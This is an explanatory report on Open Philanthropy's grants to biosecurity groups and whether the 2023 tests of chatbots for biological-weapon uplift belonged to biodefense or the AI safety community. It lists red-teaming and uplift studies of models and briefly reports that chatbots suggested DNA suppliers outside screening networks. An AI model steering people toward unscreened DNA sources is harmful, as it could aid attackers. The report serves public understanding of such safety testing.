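# Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants and the origins of the 2023 chatbot biology tests

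## The funder, the biodefense field and the tests at issue

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaker that supports work on global health, farm animal welfare, housing policy, biosecurity and the risks of artificial intelligence. Biosecurity means preventing the misuse or accidental release of dangerous biology. In 2023 several groups tested whether chatbots could help someone misuse biology. Most of the testers were biosecurity specialists, and many had received Open Philanthropy funding at some point. Open Philanthropy is also a leading supporter of the AI safety community, the researchers, funders and organizations whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI. These ties led to a dispute over whether the tests were the work of the biosecurity field or of the AI safety community.

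### Open Philanthropy and its money

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana (GiveWell, 2017). Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

Tuna and Moskovitz supply most of the money. Open Philanthropy has directed more than $4 billion in giving for them, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) reports that available assets fell by roughly half during 2022, largely because of the price of stock in Meta, Facebook's parent company. Formally, Open Philanthropy recommends grants and the couple decide. Alexander Berger, who wrote the report as chief executive, described them as giving the staff's advice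 a good deal of weight. In the earliest days, staff got approval by emailing Tuna.

### Why it chose biosecurity

The biosecurity program came out of a search for large problems that other donors had neglected. A first study by GiveWell (2014) found that the US government had spent nearly $6 billion on biosecurity in 2012, while philanthropists did very little. In June 2014, Berger put the federal figure at about $5 billion in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* and could name only one American foundation active in the area, the Skoll Global Threats Fund. The imbalance was part of the attraction, since a modest private sum might influence a much larger public one. Biosecurity also covered both a likely present danger, chiefly pandemic flu, and more speculative dangers from new biotechnology.

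Berger had a general reason for worrying more about human-made catastrophes than natural ones. If humanity had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of lasting 300,000 years would have been 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. Our survival is therefore evidence that the natural risk is low, though Berger conceded that this argument is weakened by the fact that only survivors can make the calculation. The argument does not apply to engineered pathogens, because the technology to make them is only decades old.

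AI came third on Berger's list, behind biosecurity and research on geoengineering, and he was not confident that it belonged there. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's other co-founder, rated it considerably higher. By early 2015, about five years before COVID-19 and eight before the chatbot tests, Open Philanthropy had made biosecurity its top priority among catastrophic risks, judging it the most threatening on the list "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence". Its most urgent task was to hire a full-time specialist. The biosecurity program had its own rationale, and taking one of its early grants did not make a scientist part of a project about AI.

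Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness Senior Program Officer Job Posting* set the initial budget at $10–15 million a year. Jaime Yassif got the job of leading the program. According to Open Philanthropy's *New Team Members*, she came from the US Department of Defense, where she had worked on oversight of a program to reduce weapons threats abroad. Her biography for a hearing of the U.S. Congress (2021) credits her with about $40 million in grants that "rebuilt the field", though this claim is better evidence of what the program set out to do than of what it achieved.

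### Longtermism and catastrophic biology

Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-term future, including from human extinction, is a leading moral priority. Many longtermists belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. *The Moral Value of the Far Future* (Karnofsky, 2014) describes an idea popular in that movement, that most of the people we can help do not exist yet. Anyone who accepts this idea has reason to pay a great deal for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates that reducing the extinction risk from biological weapons would cost between 10 cents and tens of dollars per year of life saved, a result that depends almost entirely on counting future lives.

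GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) says a major reason to reduce these risks is the chance that a severe catastrophe would push civilization onto a worse path, with extinction as the extreme case. Open Philanthropy held this view and distinguished it from the stricter position, which it associated with some effective altruists, that preventing extinction matters overwhelmingly more than preventing anything smaller. In 2023 it renamed the portfolio that held its AI and biosecurity work from "Longtermism" to "Global Catastrophic Risks", because it saw neither danger as only a long-term one.

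Within biology the corresponding term is global catastrophic biological risk, which means the risk of a biological event severe enough to damage civilization worldwide. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2017), in *Center for Health Security publishes first working definition of Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, announced a definition that its researchers had written with Open Philanthropy's support. It covers natural, accidental and deliberate events that could lead to sudden, extraordinary disaster that governments and the private sector together could not control. Accepting this definition requires no view about people in the far future. Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023), in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, came closer to the longtermist concern by referring to events that could severely damage civilization and potentially jeopardize its long-term survival.

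Two talks that Claire Zabel, who worked on the program, gave to effective altruists show most clearly what this meant for grantmaking. In the earlier one, Zabel (2017) set the threshold of harm above that of the 1918 flu or either world war, which implied hundreds of millions of deaths or more. At that scale, the main worry was a contagious agent, probably a virus, that someone had engineered and released on purpose. Zabel said the falling price of made-to-order DNA gave suppliers a growing incentive to skip DNA synthesis screening, which checks orders and customers for signs of danger. She also wanted people to work out what an attacker would need to cause a catastrophe, and how far off that ability was.

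A year later, Zabel's *Open Philanthropy Project Biosecurity Update (2018)* described early-career funding for people "relatively value aligned" with the program's outlook. Open Philanthropy had accepted six applicants. The funding is directly relevant to the dispute because it was meant to bring people who shared Open Philanthropy's concerns into biosecurity, in addition to the research it was funding by people already in the field.

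### The field that was already there

Most of the people already there worked in or around biodefense, the largely government-funded field that prepares for deliberate biological attack. The field expanded sharply after letters containing anthrax infected 22 people in the United States, killing five, in the autumn of 2001. *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a ten-year review from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, lists at least 60 major initiatives in fiscal years 2002 to 2004 alone, including money for eight regional research centers and the construction of eleven high-containment laboratories. *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research* describes two laws that followed. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 aimed to improve drugs, vaccines and other countermeasures against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack, and a 2006 act led to BARDA, the federal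 agency that helps develop such products.

*Avoiding the Plague*, a study from the defense think tank CSBA, reports that by fiscal year 2007 the US government was spending about $8 billion a year on defense against biological attack, about 330% more in real terms than before September 2001. Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath* reported the view that this increase had done more harm than good, and noted that the FBI's suspect in the anthrax case was an Army biodefense scientist. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected that less than 2% of federal bioweapons-related money since fiscal 2001 had gone to preventing anyone from developing, acquiring or using such weapons.

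The paymasters were many. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, named ten departments and agencies, from Health and Human Services and Defense to Agriculture and the National Science Foundation. They estimated total health security spending at $12.9 billion for fiscal 2017, with around 13% of it for programs against bioterrorism. That share comes to roughly $1.7 billion, more than a hundred times the annual budget with which Open Philanthropy planned to start. (The federal totals in these sources differ partly because each draws the boundary of the field in a different place.)

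Yet Zabel described a field that was badly short of money, which people were leaving and young researchers struggled to enter. Both accounts can be true if the federal billions went mainly to laboratories, drugs and hospital preparedness and little reached policy researchers outside government, though neither source shows this directly. If so, an Open Philanthropy grant is weaker evidence of a specialist's beliefs than is often assumed, because the specialist may have had hardly anyone else to ask for money.

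Open Philanthropy and the biodefense field still had different priorities. Anthrax, which had brought in the federal money, does terrible harm where someone releases it but does not spread from person to person as flu does, so Zabel ranked it well below a transmissible virus. She said that most discussion in the field concerned far smaller events than the ones that worried Open Philanthropy, and that talk of more than a million deaths had until recently been "kind of taboo". She partly blamed scarce funding, because small outbreaks and attacks are more common and researchers who study them can more easily show that their work is relevant. 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, a guide from a careers organization within effective altruism, likewise found that existing work often overlooked the largest dangers. Both accounts come from people who wanted biodefense to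 change, and the field's own members might have described it differently.

Some specialists welcomed the newcomers. By 2018, Zabel could cite a special journal issue on catastrophic biological risks with contributions from many of them. She also reported that skeptics feared speculative concerns would draw money away from people suffering now, and she thought their worry reasonable.

The two groups overlapped. Crystal and Matthew Watson, who added up the government's spending, both helped write the Johns Hopkins definition. Open Philanthropy also funded the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which belongs to the older tradition. Some measures serve both sets of priorities, because preparation for an ordinary outbreak can also help in an extreme one. Both groups also had reasons to study what an attacker would need. Zabel wanted the question answered for the sake of the far future, and the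 federal programs had included assessments of deliberate threats since 2001. Either group could therefore have proposed testing whether a chatbot makes an attack feasible.

### The tests and the claim about them

Five pieces of work are at issue. Some were red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it produce harmful results. Others were attempts to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other sources such as the internet. Measuring uplift properly requires a control group that does the same task without the model.

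- **Before March 2023:** OpenAI had outside experts probe GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities, biological ones among them, ahead of its release.
- **From February 2023:** Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, examined the models of Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude.
- **June 2023:** A classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had students without scientific training question chatbots about pandemic pathogens.
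- **October 2023:** SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, studied an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and alter.
- **2023, with results in January 2024:** RAND, a policy research institute, worked with Gryphon on a study of whether chatbots help in planning a biological attack.

The disputed claim is that the 2023 tests looked like the work of biodefense experts but were really the work of the AI safety community, because Open Philanthropy had funded the testers.

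As a general rule, receiving money from Open Philanthropy does not make a grantee part of the AI safety community. Berger's 2024 review covers twelve programs, and the largest grants in the organization's history went to malaria prevention and vitamin A. Biosecurity and AI risk are separate programs with separate histories, but they share a portfolio and a motive, so a grant is stronger evidence of a tie to that community for a biosecurity grantee than for a malaria charity. Answering complaints that Open Philanthropy had undue influence over the AI debate, Berger cited two papers on AI and biology as examples of disagreement among its grantees. One found that language models could help people with little training to develop pathogens; the other, from RAND, found no added risk from current models. His answer confirmed a funding connection to some of this research and showed that the funding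 had not produced agreement.

"The work of the AI safety community" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the community funded a test, carried it out, or had the idea for it.

Funding can be connected to a piece of work more or less directly. A project grant, tied to a stated task, may pay for the test itself. General support, which a recipient may spend as it chooses, keeps an organization running and so supports all its work. Funding lineage, the chain of past grants behind the people and organizations involved, is a less direct connection and exists whether or not any grant paid for the work in question. Investments complicate this further. According to the Washington Examiner (2026), in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and in 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth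 around $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. When Anthropic hires a consultant, the company pays the fee, even though a leading funder of AI safety owned part of it, and owning part of a company is not evidence that the owner asked for a particular test.

If the claim is about people, it is true when the testers belong to the AI safety community, meaning that catastrophic risk from AI is their main concern. Grants are poor evidence of this, because donors often pick recipients who already agree with them but sometimes support recipients who do not. Careers, memberships and public statements are better evidence, but they can also be ambiguous. Yassif, for example, went from the Defense Department to Open Philanthropy and then to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers.

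Initiative concerns who proposed the test, chose its question and decided to go ahead with it. The useful evidence is contracts, requests and the accounts of those involved. For example, an employee whose main worry is AI catastrophe may suggest a test that a company then commissions without any grant. In that case the initiative comes from the community worried about AI catastrophe, although its philanthropic money does not pay for the test.

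One of these can be present without the others. In an invented example, a foundation devoted to preventing house fires gives a chemistry student a scholarship. She studies pigments, takes a university post and hears no more from the foundation. Ten years later a battery maker hires her to test whether its new cell can catch fire, because its insurer has asked. The scholarship helped to make her a chemist, so there is funding lineage, but the company pays for the test, the insurer prompted it, and she has no particular interest in house fires.

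Suppose instead that she has become a committed campaigner for fire prevention. The people now come from the movement, while the money and the initiative come from the same places as before. Or suppose that the foundation persuades the company to run the test, and the company hires a chemist with no connection to the cause. Then only the initiative comes from the foundation. If the company has the idea, picks the same chemist and persuades the foundation to pay the laboratory bill, only the money comes from the foundation.

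Without the scholarship, she might have found another way to pay for her degree. If she had never become a chemist, the battery maker would probably have hired somebody else, since its insurer was waiting.

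## What the grant records show

Open Philanthropy's grant pages usually give the amount, the program that made the grant and a sentence or two on its purpose. These pages and similar ones kept by Good Ventures show that four of the groups behind the 2023 tests (Gryphon Scientific, a laboratory at MIT, SecureBio and RAND) had received Open Philanthropy money before they published results. None of the stated purposes mentioned AI, although two of RAND's grants came from Open Philanthropy's AI program.

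A grant's stated purpose is useful evidence, but it is not independent, because Open Philanthropy wrote the descriptions. On many of the pages, it also notes that the recipient's staff reviewed the text before publication.

### Health-security centers

Some of the largest sums went to policy centers that ran none of the five tests. Their grants show what the biosecurity program funded before ChatGPT.

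In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security a three-year, $16 million grant. According to NonProfit PRO's *JHU Center for Health Security Receives $16M Grant from Open Philanthropy Project*, the center would study serious biological risks, assess how new technologies might reduce or increase them, improve biosafety norms and raise awareness among policymakers. The technology that most worried Open Philanthropy's biosecurity staff at the time was made-to-order DNA, though "new technologies" could also include AI. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security — Biosecurity, Global Health Security* lists two more three-year grants, $20,192,755 in September 2019 and $10 million in 2023. The three grants total about $46 million and average $5.3 million, $6.7 million and $3.3 million a year, respectively.

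Open Philanthropy also gave the center $3,908,161 over three years for its doctoral program, including scholarships for students pursuing careers in biosecurity. Smaller grants paid for an early-career scholars program. These grants were unrelated to chatbots, but they affected who was later available to test them.

Open Philanthropy explained its funding of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in unusual detail. *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support* describes a grant of $6 million over three years from October 2017. About $2.1 million was for staff, $2.65 million for direct project costs, $750,000 for ideas that might arise during the grant, and $500,000 for overhead. Jaime Yassif, who investigated the grant, had particular confidence in Elizabeth Cameron, the head of NTI's biosecurity program and a former White House official responsible for global health security and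 biodefense.

Open Philanthropy did not expect NTI to focus on global catastrophes as much as Open Philanthropy itself did. It hoped for "a moderate level of engagement" with that focus and for some results relevant to such risks. This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy knowingly funded people who did not hold all its views, although it dates from 2017 and concerns an organization that tested no chatbots. Open Philanthropy also thought NTI was unlikely to find substantial general support for its biosecurity program elsewhere, which fits the suspicion that biosecurity specialists outside government had few other donors to ask.

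About a year later Yassif moved to NTI herself. NTI announced her arrival together with a new $1.9 million grant from Open Philanthropy for the projects she would run. Open Philanthropy then gave $8 million over three years, an amount it revised in August 2020 and January 2021. It also gave $500,000 for work on COVID-19 in 2020 and $1.25 million in 2021. In 2023 it gave $7,831,500 over three years for work that included making gene synthesis safer around the world. The six grants total about $25.5 million.

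Open Philanthropy described the 2017 grant as meant to expand and sustain NTI's biosecurity program, and most of the later ones as meant to reduce "global catastrophic biological risks", a term it had helped to establish. The grant pages don't show whether NTI had adopted its funder's priorities or Open Philanthropy was describing the same kind of work in its own terms.

### DNA synthesis screening

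Screening DNA orders is more closely related to the chatbot tests than policy research is. A person with the right skills could build a virus from made-to-order DNA, but a chatbot's advice on how to obtain the virus is much less useful if the supplier refuses the order.

Many DNA suppliers screen orders voluntarily. No country required screening by law when Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, published its donor recommendation *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science*. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, cite an estimate that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, monitor about 80% of the DNA made worldwide.

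Conventional screening uses software to find suspicious matches and experts to review them, which is slow and expensive. Secrecy is also a problem because customers may not want anyone to see their designs, which can be trade secrets, and a complete list of dangerous sequences would be useful to an attacker.

SecureDNA, the free system that Baum and colleagues built, is meant to solve both. It cuts each order into overlapping stretches of 30 or 42 DNA letters, translates the order into short pieces of protein, and compares all of these with a database of stretches from dangerous viruses, toxins and other pathogens. The database includes predicted variants that would probably have the same function, and the developers have removed stretches that also occur in harmless organisms.

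SecureDNA compares DNA sequences without revealing them. A one-way function, called a hash, turns each stretch of DNA into a code, and identical stretches produce identical codes. Hashing alone is not safe, because an attacker could calculate the code for every possible short stretch and find which one matches. SecureDNA therefore adds a secret key, which it keeps on servers separate from both the DNA maker and the database. The DNA maker disguises each stretch with a random value before sending it to those servers. The servers apply the key without having access to the sequence, and the DNA maker then removes the disguise and sends the resulting code to the database to be compared.

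No server holds the whole key. In Baum and colleagues' example, any three of five servers can do the calculation together, but combining the data from only two reveals nothing. The system regularly changes the pieces of the key, so a thief would have to break into three servers between changes.

SecureDNA can also automate part of the check on customers. A laboratory with permission to work with a pathogen attaches a certificate from its biosafety officer, and the system then allows the order. In a trial on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China, over 99% of sequences passed, and the developers found no random false alarms.

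Private donors paid for all of this. Baum and colleagues name Open Philanthropy, the Aphorism Foundation, Effective Giving and an anonymous philanthropist from mainland China, whose money went to Tsinghua University. They took no government money, to preserve the project's international neutrality, and they report that the funders had no role in the research. Open Philanthropy had granted the MIT Media Lab $890,000 over three years for research on secure screening, to be shared with Aarhus University, Northeastern University and the Weizmann Institute of Science.

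NTI worked on a different tool, and in February 2024 it launched the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organization that offers suppliers software for screening orders and customers. NTI (2024) said that philanthropic donors would cover the initial operating costs, but did not name them. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant to NTI was partly for safeguarding gene synthesis, but Open Philanthropy may not have paid to start IBBIS. Founders Pledge recommended that donors give IBBIS unrestricted money for its first three years, so other donors are at least as plausible.

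DNA screening began independently of AI. Baum and colleagues trace the recommendation to screen all DNA orders back to 2006, and in 2021 MIT filed a patent application connected with their system. Their paper lists several weaknesses of voluntary screening, one of which is that chatbots suggest ordering from companies outside the consortium.

Kevin Esvelt, whose group was behind the 2023 classroom exercise, was also the senior MIT researcher on SecureDNA. That work gave him a reason to ask chatbots about DNA suppliers. It also gave him an interest in the answer, since evidence that chatbots send people to suppliers who do not screen strengthens the case for universal screening. This possible bias comes from biosecurity rather than a concern with AI itself.

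### The groups that ran the tests

Several grant pages have no date. Where a later page gives the month of the earlier support, the table below uses that month. Open Philanthropy also revised some amounts after the award, and the table gives the revised figure unless otherwise noted.

| Recipient | Amount and term | Awarded | Stated purpose | Before the tests? | Did the stated purpose mention AI? |
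|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | $16 million, 3 years | 2017 | Health security research and advocacy | Yes | No |
| Johns Hopkins | $20.2 million, 3 years | September 2019 | Biosecurity and catastrophic risks from pathogens | Yes | No |
| Johns Hopkins | $10 million, 3 years | 2023 | Biosecurity | Same year | Not in the grant's title |
| NTI | $6 million, 3 years | October 2017 | Expanding its biosecurity program | Yes | No |
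| NTI | $1.9 million, 3 years | November 2018 | Reducing catastrophic biological risks | Yes | No |
| NTI | $8 million, 3 years | By August 2020 | Biosecurity program | Yes | No |
| NTI | $7.8 million, 3 years | 2023 | Catastrophic biological risks, including safer gene synthesis | Same year | No |
| MIT and partners | $890,000, 3 years | Undated | Secure DNA screening | Unknown | No |
| Esvelt's MIT group | $1 million, 2 years | March 2019 | Catastrophic risks, global health and animal welfare | Yes | No |
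| Esvelt's MIT group | $1 million, 2 years | March 2021 | Biosecurity | Yes | No |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for Esvelt's group | $451,571, 2 years | November 2021 | Collaboration with the group | Yes | No |
| Esvelt's MIT group | $2.6 million, 3 years | December 2022 | Mainly early detection of biological threats | Yes | No |
| Gryphon | $2 million, 3 years | May 2020 | Data on laboratory safety | Yes | No |
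| SecureBio | $1.4 million, 3 years | November 2022 | Risks from advanced biotechnology | Yes | No |
| SecureBio | $340,000, later $570,000 | August 2023 | Early warning of pathogens | Yes | No |
| RAND | $5.5 million | April 2023 | Fellowships and research on emerging technology | Before the results | No, but from the AI program |
| RAND | $10 million, perhaps later $14 million | May 2023 | Biosecurity | Before the results | No |
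| RAND | $10.5 million | October 2023 | Policy training, graduate school and China research, among others | Before the results | No, but from the AI program |
| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 | AI safety | Yes | Yes |

Gryphon is the clearest case of an organization that Open Philanthropy had funded, but not for its chatbot work. According to Open Philanthropy's *Gryphon Scientific — Empirical Biosafety Research*, the company would collect data to fill gaps in knowledge of laboratory safety, with the aim of making catastrophic accidents less likely. If the three-year grant ran from its award in May 2020, it ended in about May 2023 and overlapped by roughly three months with Gryphon's work for Anthropic, which began in February 2023. But the grant was for a different project, and Open Philanthropy made it two and a half years before the release of ChatGPT. A grant for one project can ease a company's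 finances generally, but that is very different from paying for another project.

Esvelt's group had a longer and looser connection. Esvelt could spend the first million dollars, from Open Philanthropy, on research into catastrophic risks, global health or animal welfare. The second million was for "topics related to biosecurity", the only description given in Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology Media Lab — Kevin Esvelt's Research (2021)*. Open Philanthropy's December 2022 grant of $2,648,881 was running when the students did their exercise in June 2023. It was "primarily" for early detection, so it could also pay for other work. Including the money that came through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the group had at least $5.1 million in Open Philanthropy grants before the exercise.

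SecureBio's main grant is the hardest to classify. Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio $1,420,937 for research on "reducing risks from advanced biotechnology", a purpose broad enough to cover a study of whether an AI model helps people obtain a virus. The grant was running when SecureBio did its study in October 2023. Unlike Gryphon's grant, it could therefore have paid for the study without any change to its terms. The later SecureBio grant was narrower and funded a pathogen early-warning project under Jeff Kaufman.

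RAND is the only one of the four that received money from Open Philanthropy's AI program before its results appeared. In April 2023 it received $5.5 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, Matheny assigned the money to a technology policy training program and a research fund on emerging technology and security. AI appears in that record only in the name of the program that made the grant. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described the money as funding for research on "potential risks from advanced AI", but that is the program's name, not the purpose Good Ventures recorded. The name is still relevant because Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, had recommended the gift.

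Muehlhauser's program gave RAND another $10.5 million in October 2023. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists RAND's graduate school and a new center for research on China among the grant's uses, so even money from the AI program could go to other subjects.

Politico reported a separate $10 million gift to RAND for biosecurity in May 2023. Open Philanthropy also has an undated page for a $14 million gift to RAND, which Matheny assigned to biosecurity research and to training people for the field. The two are probably the same gift, later increased. Open Philanthropy increased other grants after making them, and its pages for repeat grants usually mention the earlier support, but the $14 million page mentions no earlier biosecurity support. However, the page also lacks the notice of a changed amount that usually accompanies an increase. If the gifts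 were separate, RAND received $24 million for biosecurity rather than $14 million.

The four groups received about $35 million before they published results, counting the May gift at $10 million. RAND received $26 million of that, including $16 million from the AI program, so a claim about the four groups' funding as a whole is mostly about RAND. The other $9 million or so went to Gryphon, SecureBio and Esvelt's group, and none of it came from the AI program.

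The only grant in the table with an openly AI-related purpose went to OpenAI, the company that ran the GPT-4 tests. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and an Open Philanthropy spokesman described the grant as support for work on AI safety, not an investment. The grant shows an old tie between the two organizations, but it is weak evidence about the tests, which came six years later.

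Concern about catastrophic risk also motivated the biosecurity grants. Andrew Snyder-Beattie investigated or recommended the grants to Gryphon and for RAND's biosecurity work, and the 2019 grant to Johns Hopkins. He also co-wrote the 2017 paper that justified spending on biosecurity largely by counting future lives.

### How much the testers depended on the money

A grant matters more to a recipient that has little other income. Measuring this requires dividing the grant money for a given year by the recipient's income that year and comparing the result with its government contracts. Open Philanthropy's pages list neither the income nor the contracts, so each tester's dependence on the grants in 2023 is unknown, and only the grant money can be estimated.

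Gryphon's grant was worth about $667,000 a year, which would have been a third of the income of a company earning $2 million but less than 7% for one earning $10 million. It is impossible to say whether Open Philanthropy was a major client without knowing the value of Gryphon's federal contracts, the natural comparison for a biosecurity consultancy.

Esvelt's group received about $883,000 a year from the December 2022 grant and roughly $226,000 a year through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, assuming that money was spread evenly across the years. Together these come to about $1.1 million for 2023. The university's accounts would not be enough to work out what share of the group's total support this was, because the university also provides the laboratory with salaries, space and equipment.

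SecureBio's main grant provided about $474,000 a year. If SecureBio also spent the original $340,000 early-warning grant within 2023, it had about $814,000 from Open Philanthropy that year, which would be more than half its income if that income was below $1.6 million. As a small nonprofit, SecureBio may well have depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, but its 2023 income is needed to confirm this.

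RAND received much more money but was probably less dependent on it. It is a large institution with many government clients, and if its 2023 income was above $260 million, the $26 million in gifts that year made up less than 10% of it. Individual research teams may have relied on the gifts far more than RAND as a whole did. This can be hard to see from an institution's total income, especially when its president decides where the money goes.

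There is stronger evidence that two other recipients depended on Open Philanthropy. In 2017, Open Philanthropy doubted that NTI would find general support elsewhere, though it expected others to pay for particular projects. Politico reported that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that Matheny had founded, got almost all its funding from Open Philanthropy, including $55 million before its 2019 launch and $42 million in 2021. No comparable statement is available for any of the four testers.

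### What a grant database leaves out

Some of the money reaches a group through an intermediary. Open Philanthropy made four grants to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that assists university researchers, for its work with Esvelt's group, and later added $100,000 by the same route. A search for grants to MIT would miss this money, about $550,000 in total. Such regranting is harder to trace when the intermediary chooses the final recipient. Open Philanthropy also funded fellows at RAND through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in policy jobs.

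Other donors' grants may be recorded in their own databases or not at all. The FTX Future Fund spent money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business until the business collapsed in November 2022. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another prominent funder of work on catastrophic risks. Both had links to effective altruism or the AI safety community, and a grant from either would be as relevant to the dispute as one from Open Philanthropy. The paper by Baum and colleagues lists neither among SecureDNA's funders, but this doesn't show whether either funded the chatbot tests. Three of the four donors in the paper's acknowledgements were not Open Philanthropy, so a single database gives only a partial record of funding.

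Open Philanthropy may also leave a grant out of its database or publish it late. When Politico asked in 2023 how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon's fellows beyond an initial sum of about $3 million, its spokesman would not give a figure and said the number was still changing. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic is not a grant, so it would not appear in the database.

Grant records show even less about advice, because a program officer can suggest a study to a researcher, introduce a laboratory to a company or recommend a specialist for a contract without spending anything. The absence of a relevant grant is therefore weak evidence that the funder had no influence. It is just as easy to overestimate the funder's influence from a large grant, which appears prominently in the database even if the funder and the recipient had little contact after the award.

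Revised amounts cause a smaller problem. Open Philanthropy changed the figure for SecureBio's early-warning grant from $340,000 to $570,000 in October 2024, a year after SecureBio's study of the open-weight model. Using the new figure to describe SecureBio's funding at the time of the study overstates the grant by $230,000.

### Funding in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy remained an important funder of most of these groups. The 2023 grants to Johns Hopkins and NTI ran into 2026, and the December 2022 grant to Esvelt's group ran until late 2025. Sometime after making that grant, Open Philanthropy gave the group another $264,000 for its research and related activities.

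Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* records $4 million in general support over three years from November 2024, which SecureBio could also spend on its AI work. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* records another $3.43 million in February 2025 for SecureBio's early-warning program.

Open Philanthropy also made grants explicitly for AI testing. Its grant *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* provided $37,000 in March 2025 to measure how well a group of experts did on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions used to judge AI models. Another grant, of $18,550, paid for a website tracking the performance of leading models in biology. Both came from the AI program and were far smaller than SecureBio's other grants. In the published record, SecureBio received money explicitly for AI testing only after it had done its first test. This makes it less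 likely that such grants brought SecureBio into the subject, although its 2022 grant was flexible enough that the record cannot rule this out.

The AI program also continued to support RAND. Open Philanthropy gave $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, after a grant in July 2024. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records a further $2.5 million in May 2025. The biggest change was a $10 million gift from Open Philanthropy in September 2025, if *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026), from the grant-data aggregator Longterm Wiki, is correct.

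Funding for DNA screening was less secure. In 2026 a group within IBBIS that sets standards for identifying dangerous sequences asked donors on Manifund, a website for funding individual projects, for between $162,500 and $539,800 to keep going for another year.

By then AI companies had also become a source of money. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI's for-profit company, granted SecureBio $17.2 million to expand its system for detecting outbreaks. SecureBio's six grants from Open Philanthropy since 2022 total about $9.5 million. The OpenAI Foundation's grant doesn't fund SecureBio's separate division that tests AI models, but the companies whose models are tested commonly pay for that work. OpenAI covered SecureBio's costs for evaluating its GPT-5.5 model. Even so, SecureBio published criticisms of that model's safeguards while the foundation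 was considering the grant.

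## What careers and affiliations show

Open Philanthropy funded the training of individual specialists as well as institutions, so some people had ties to it that do not appear in the grants to their employers. Their careers also show what they chose to work on before the funding began.

### Training programs

The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative (ELBI), a part-time, year-long fellowship now at Johns Hopkins, is older than Open Philanthropy's biosecurity program. According to the UPMC Center for Health Security (2016), as the Johns Hopkins center was then called, the fellowship began in 2012 with backing from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction. The Defense Department paid for the first five years but planned not to renew its support, for reasons Open Philanthropy understood to be unrelated to the program's quality.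 Open Philanthropy took over the funding with a three-year grant of $2,744,000, which the center announced in October 2016.

Open Philanthropy's stated reasons were all about biosecurity. It said that the field had too few people, that people in its different branches had little contact with one another, and that the government needed more expertise. It expected the shortage of specialists to limit its own efforts to expand the field.

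Over the following years, fewer fellows came from the US federal government. In the 2016 class, the last before the grant, 13 of the 28 fellows worked directly for the federal government, and five more worked for its contractors. Counting Congress, seven of the 30 fellows in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's 2022 announcement worked for the federal government, as did four of the 31 in the next one, *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2023). The new funder may have contributed to this decline, but the center had also opened the program to nearly every country, and many of the newer fellows came from bodies such as the World Health Organization, NATO and Europol.

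Fellows from very different institutions met in these classes. The 2022 class included an Army researcher, an official from the US intelligence director's office and two people from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that studied threats to humanity's survival, including AI. Five months before the classroom exercise at MIT, three of the 2023 fellows gave MIT as their employer. The announcement doesn't name their laboratories or mention AI, so the MIT connection is a reason to look further but isn't evidence that ELBI alumni designed the exercise.

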